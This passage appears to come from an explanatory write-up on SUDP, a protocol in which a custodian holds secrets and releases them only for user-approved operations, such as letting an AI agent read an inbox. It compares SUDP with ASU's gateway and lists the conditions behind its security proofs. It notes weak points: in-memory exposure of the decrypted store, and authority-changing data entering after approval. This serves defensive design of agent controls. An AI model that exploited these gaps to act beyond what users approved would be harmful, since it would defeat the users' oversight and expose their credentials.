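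SUDP protects credentials better than ASU's gateway, which has to hold them in working form. In SUDP, the passkey also produces a value from which the user's device derives the key that unlocks the stored secrets, so a thief who copied the custodian's disk would get only encrypted data. But the custodian decrypts its whole store in memory during an approved operation, and malicious code running on the custodian at that moment could read all the secrets.

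A user can also sign a standing grant that allows unlimited uses until it expires, for example to let an agent read an inbox. The custodian's record of the grant contains the unlocking key, so the custodian can open the store without asking the user again until the grant expires. A short expiry time therefore limits access to the secrets as well as the agent's actions.

Yu and colleagues prove their security claims by hand under three conditions on the operation:

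- The operation *o* contains every field that affects what the action is authorised to do.
- The user's device displays *o* completely and accurately.
- Nothing that affects that authority enters after the approval.

Looking up V-118's bank account after the manager signs the monitor order would violate the last condition. Whoever builds the system must provide the trusted display, and the SUDP paper doesn't test whether approvers notice an attack. In its speed test, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used a simulated passkey device and excluded the time the user needs to decide.
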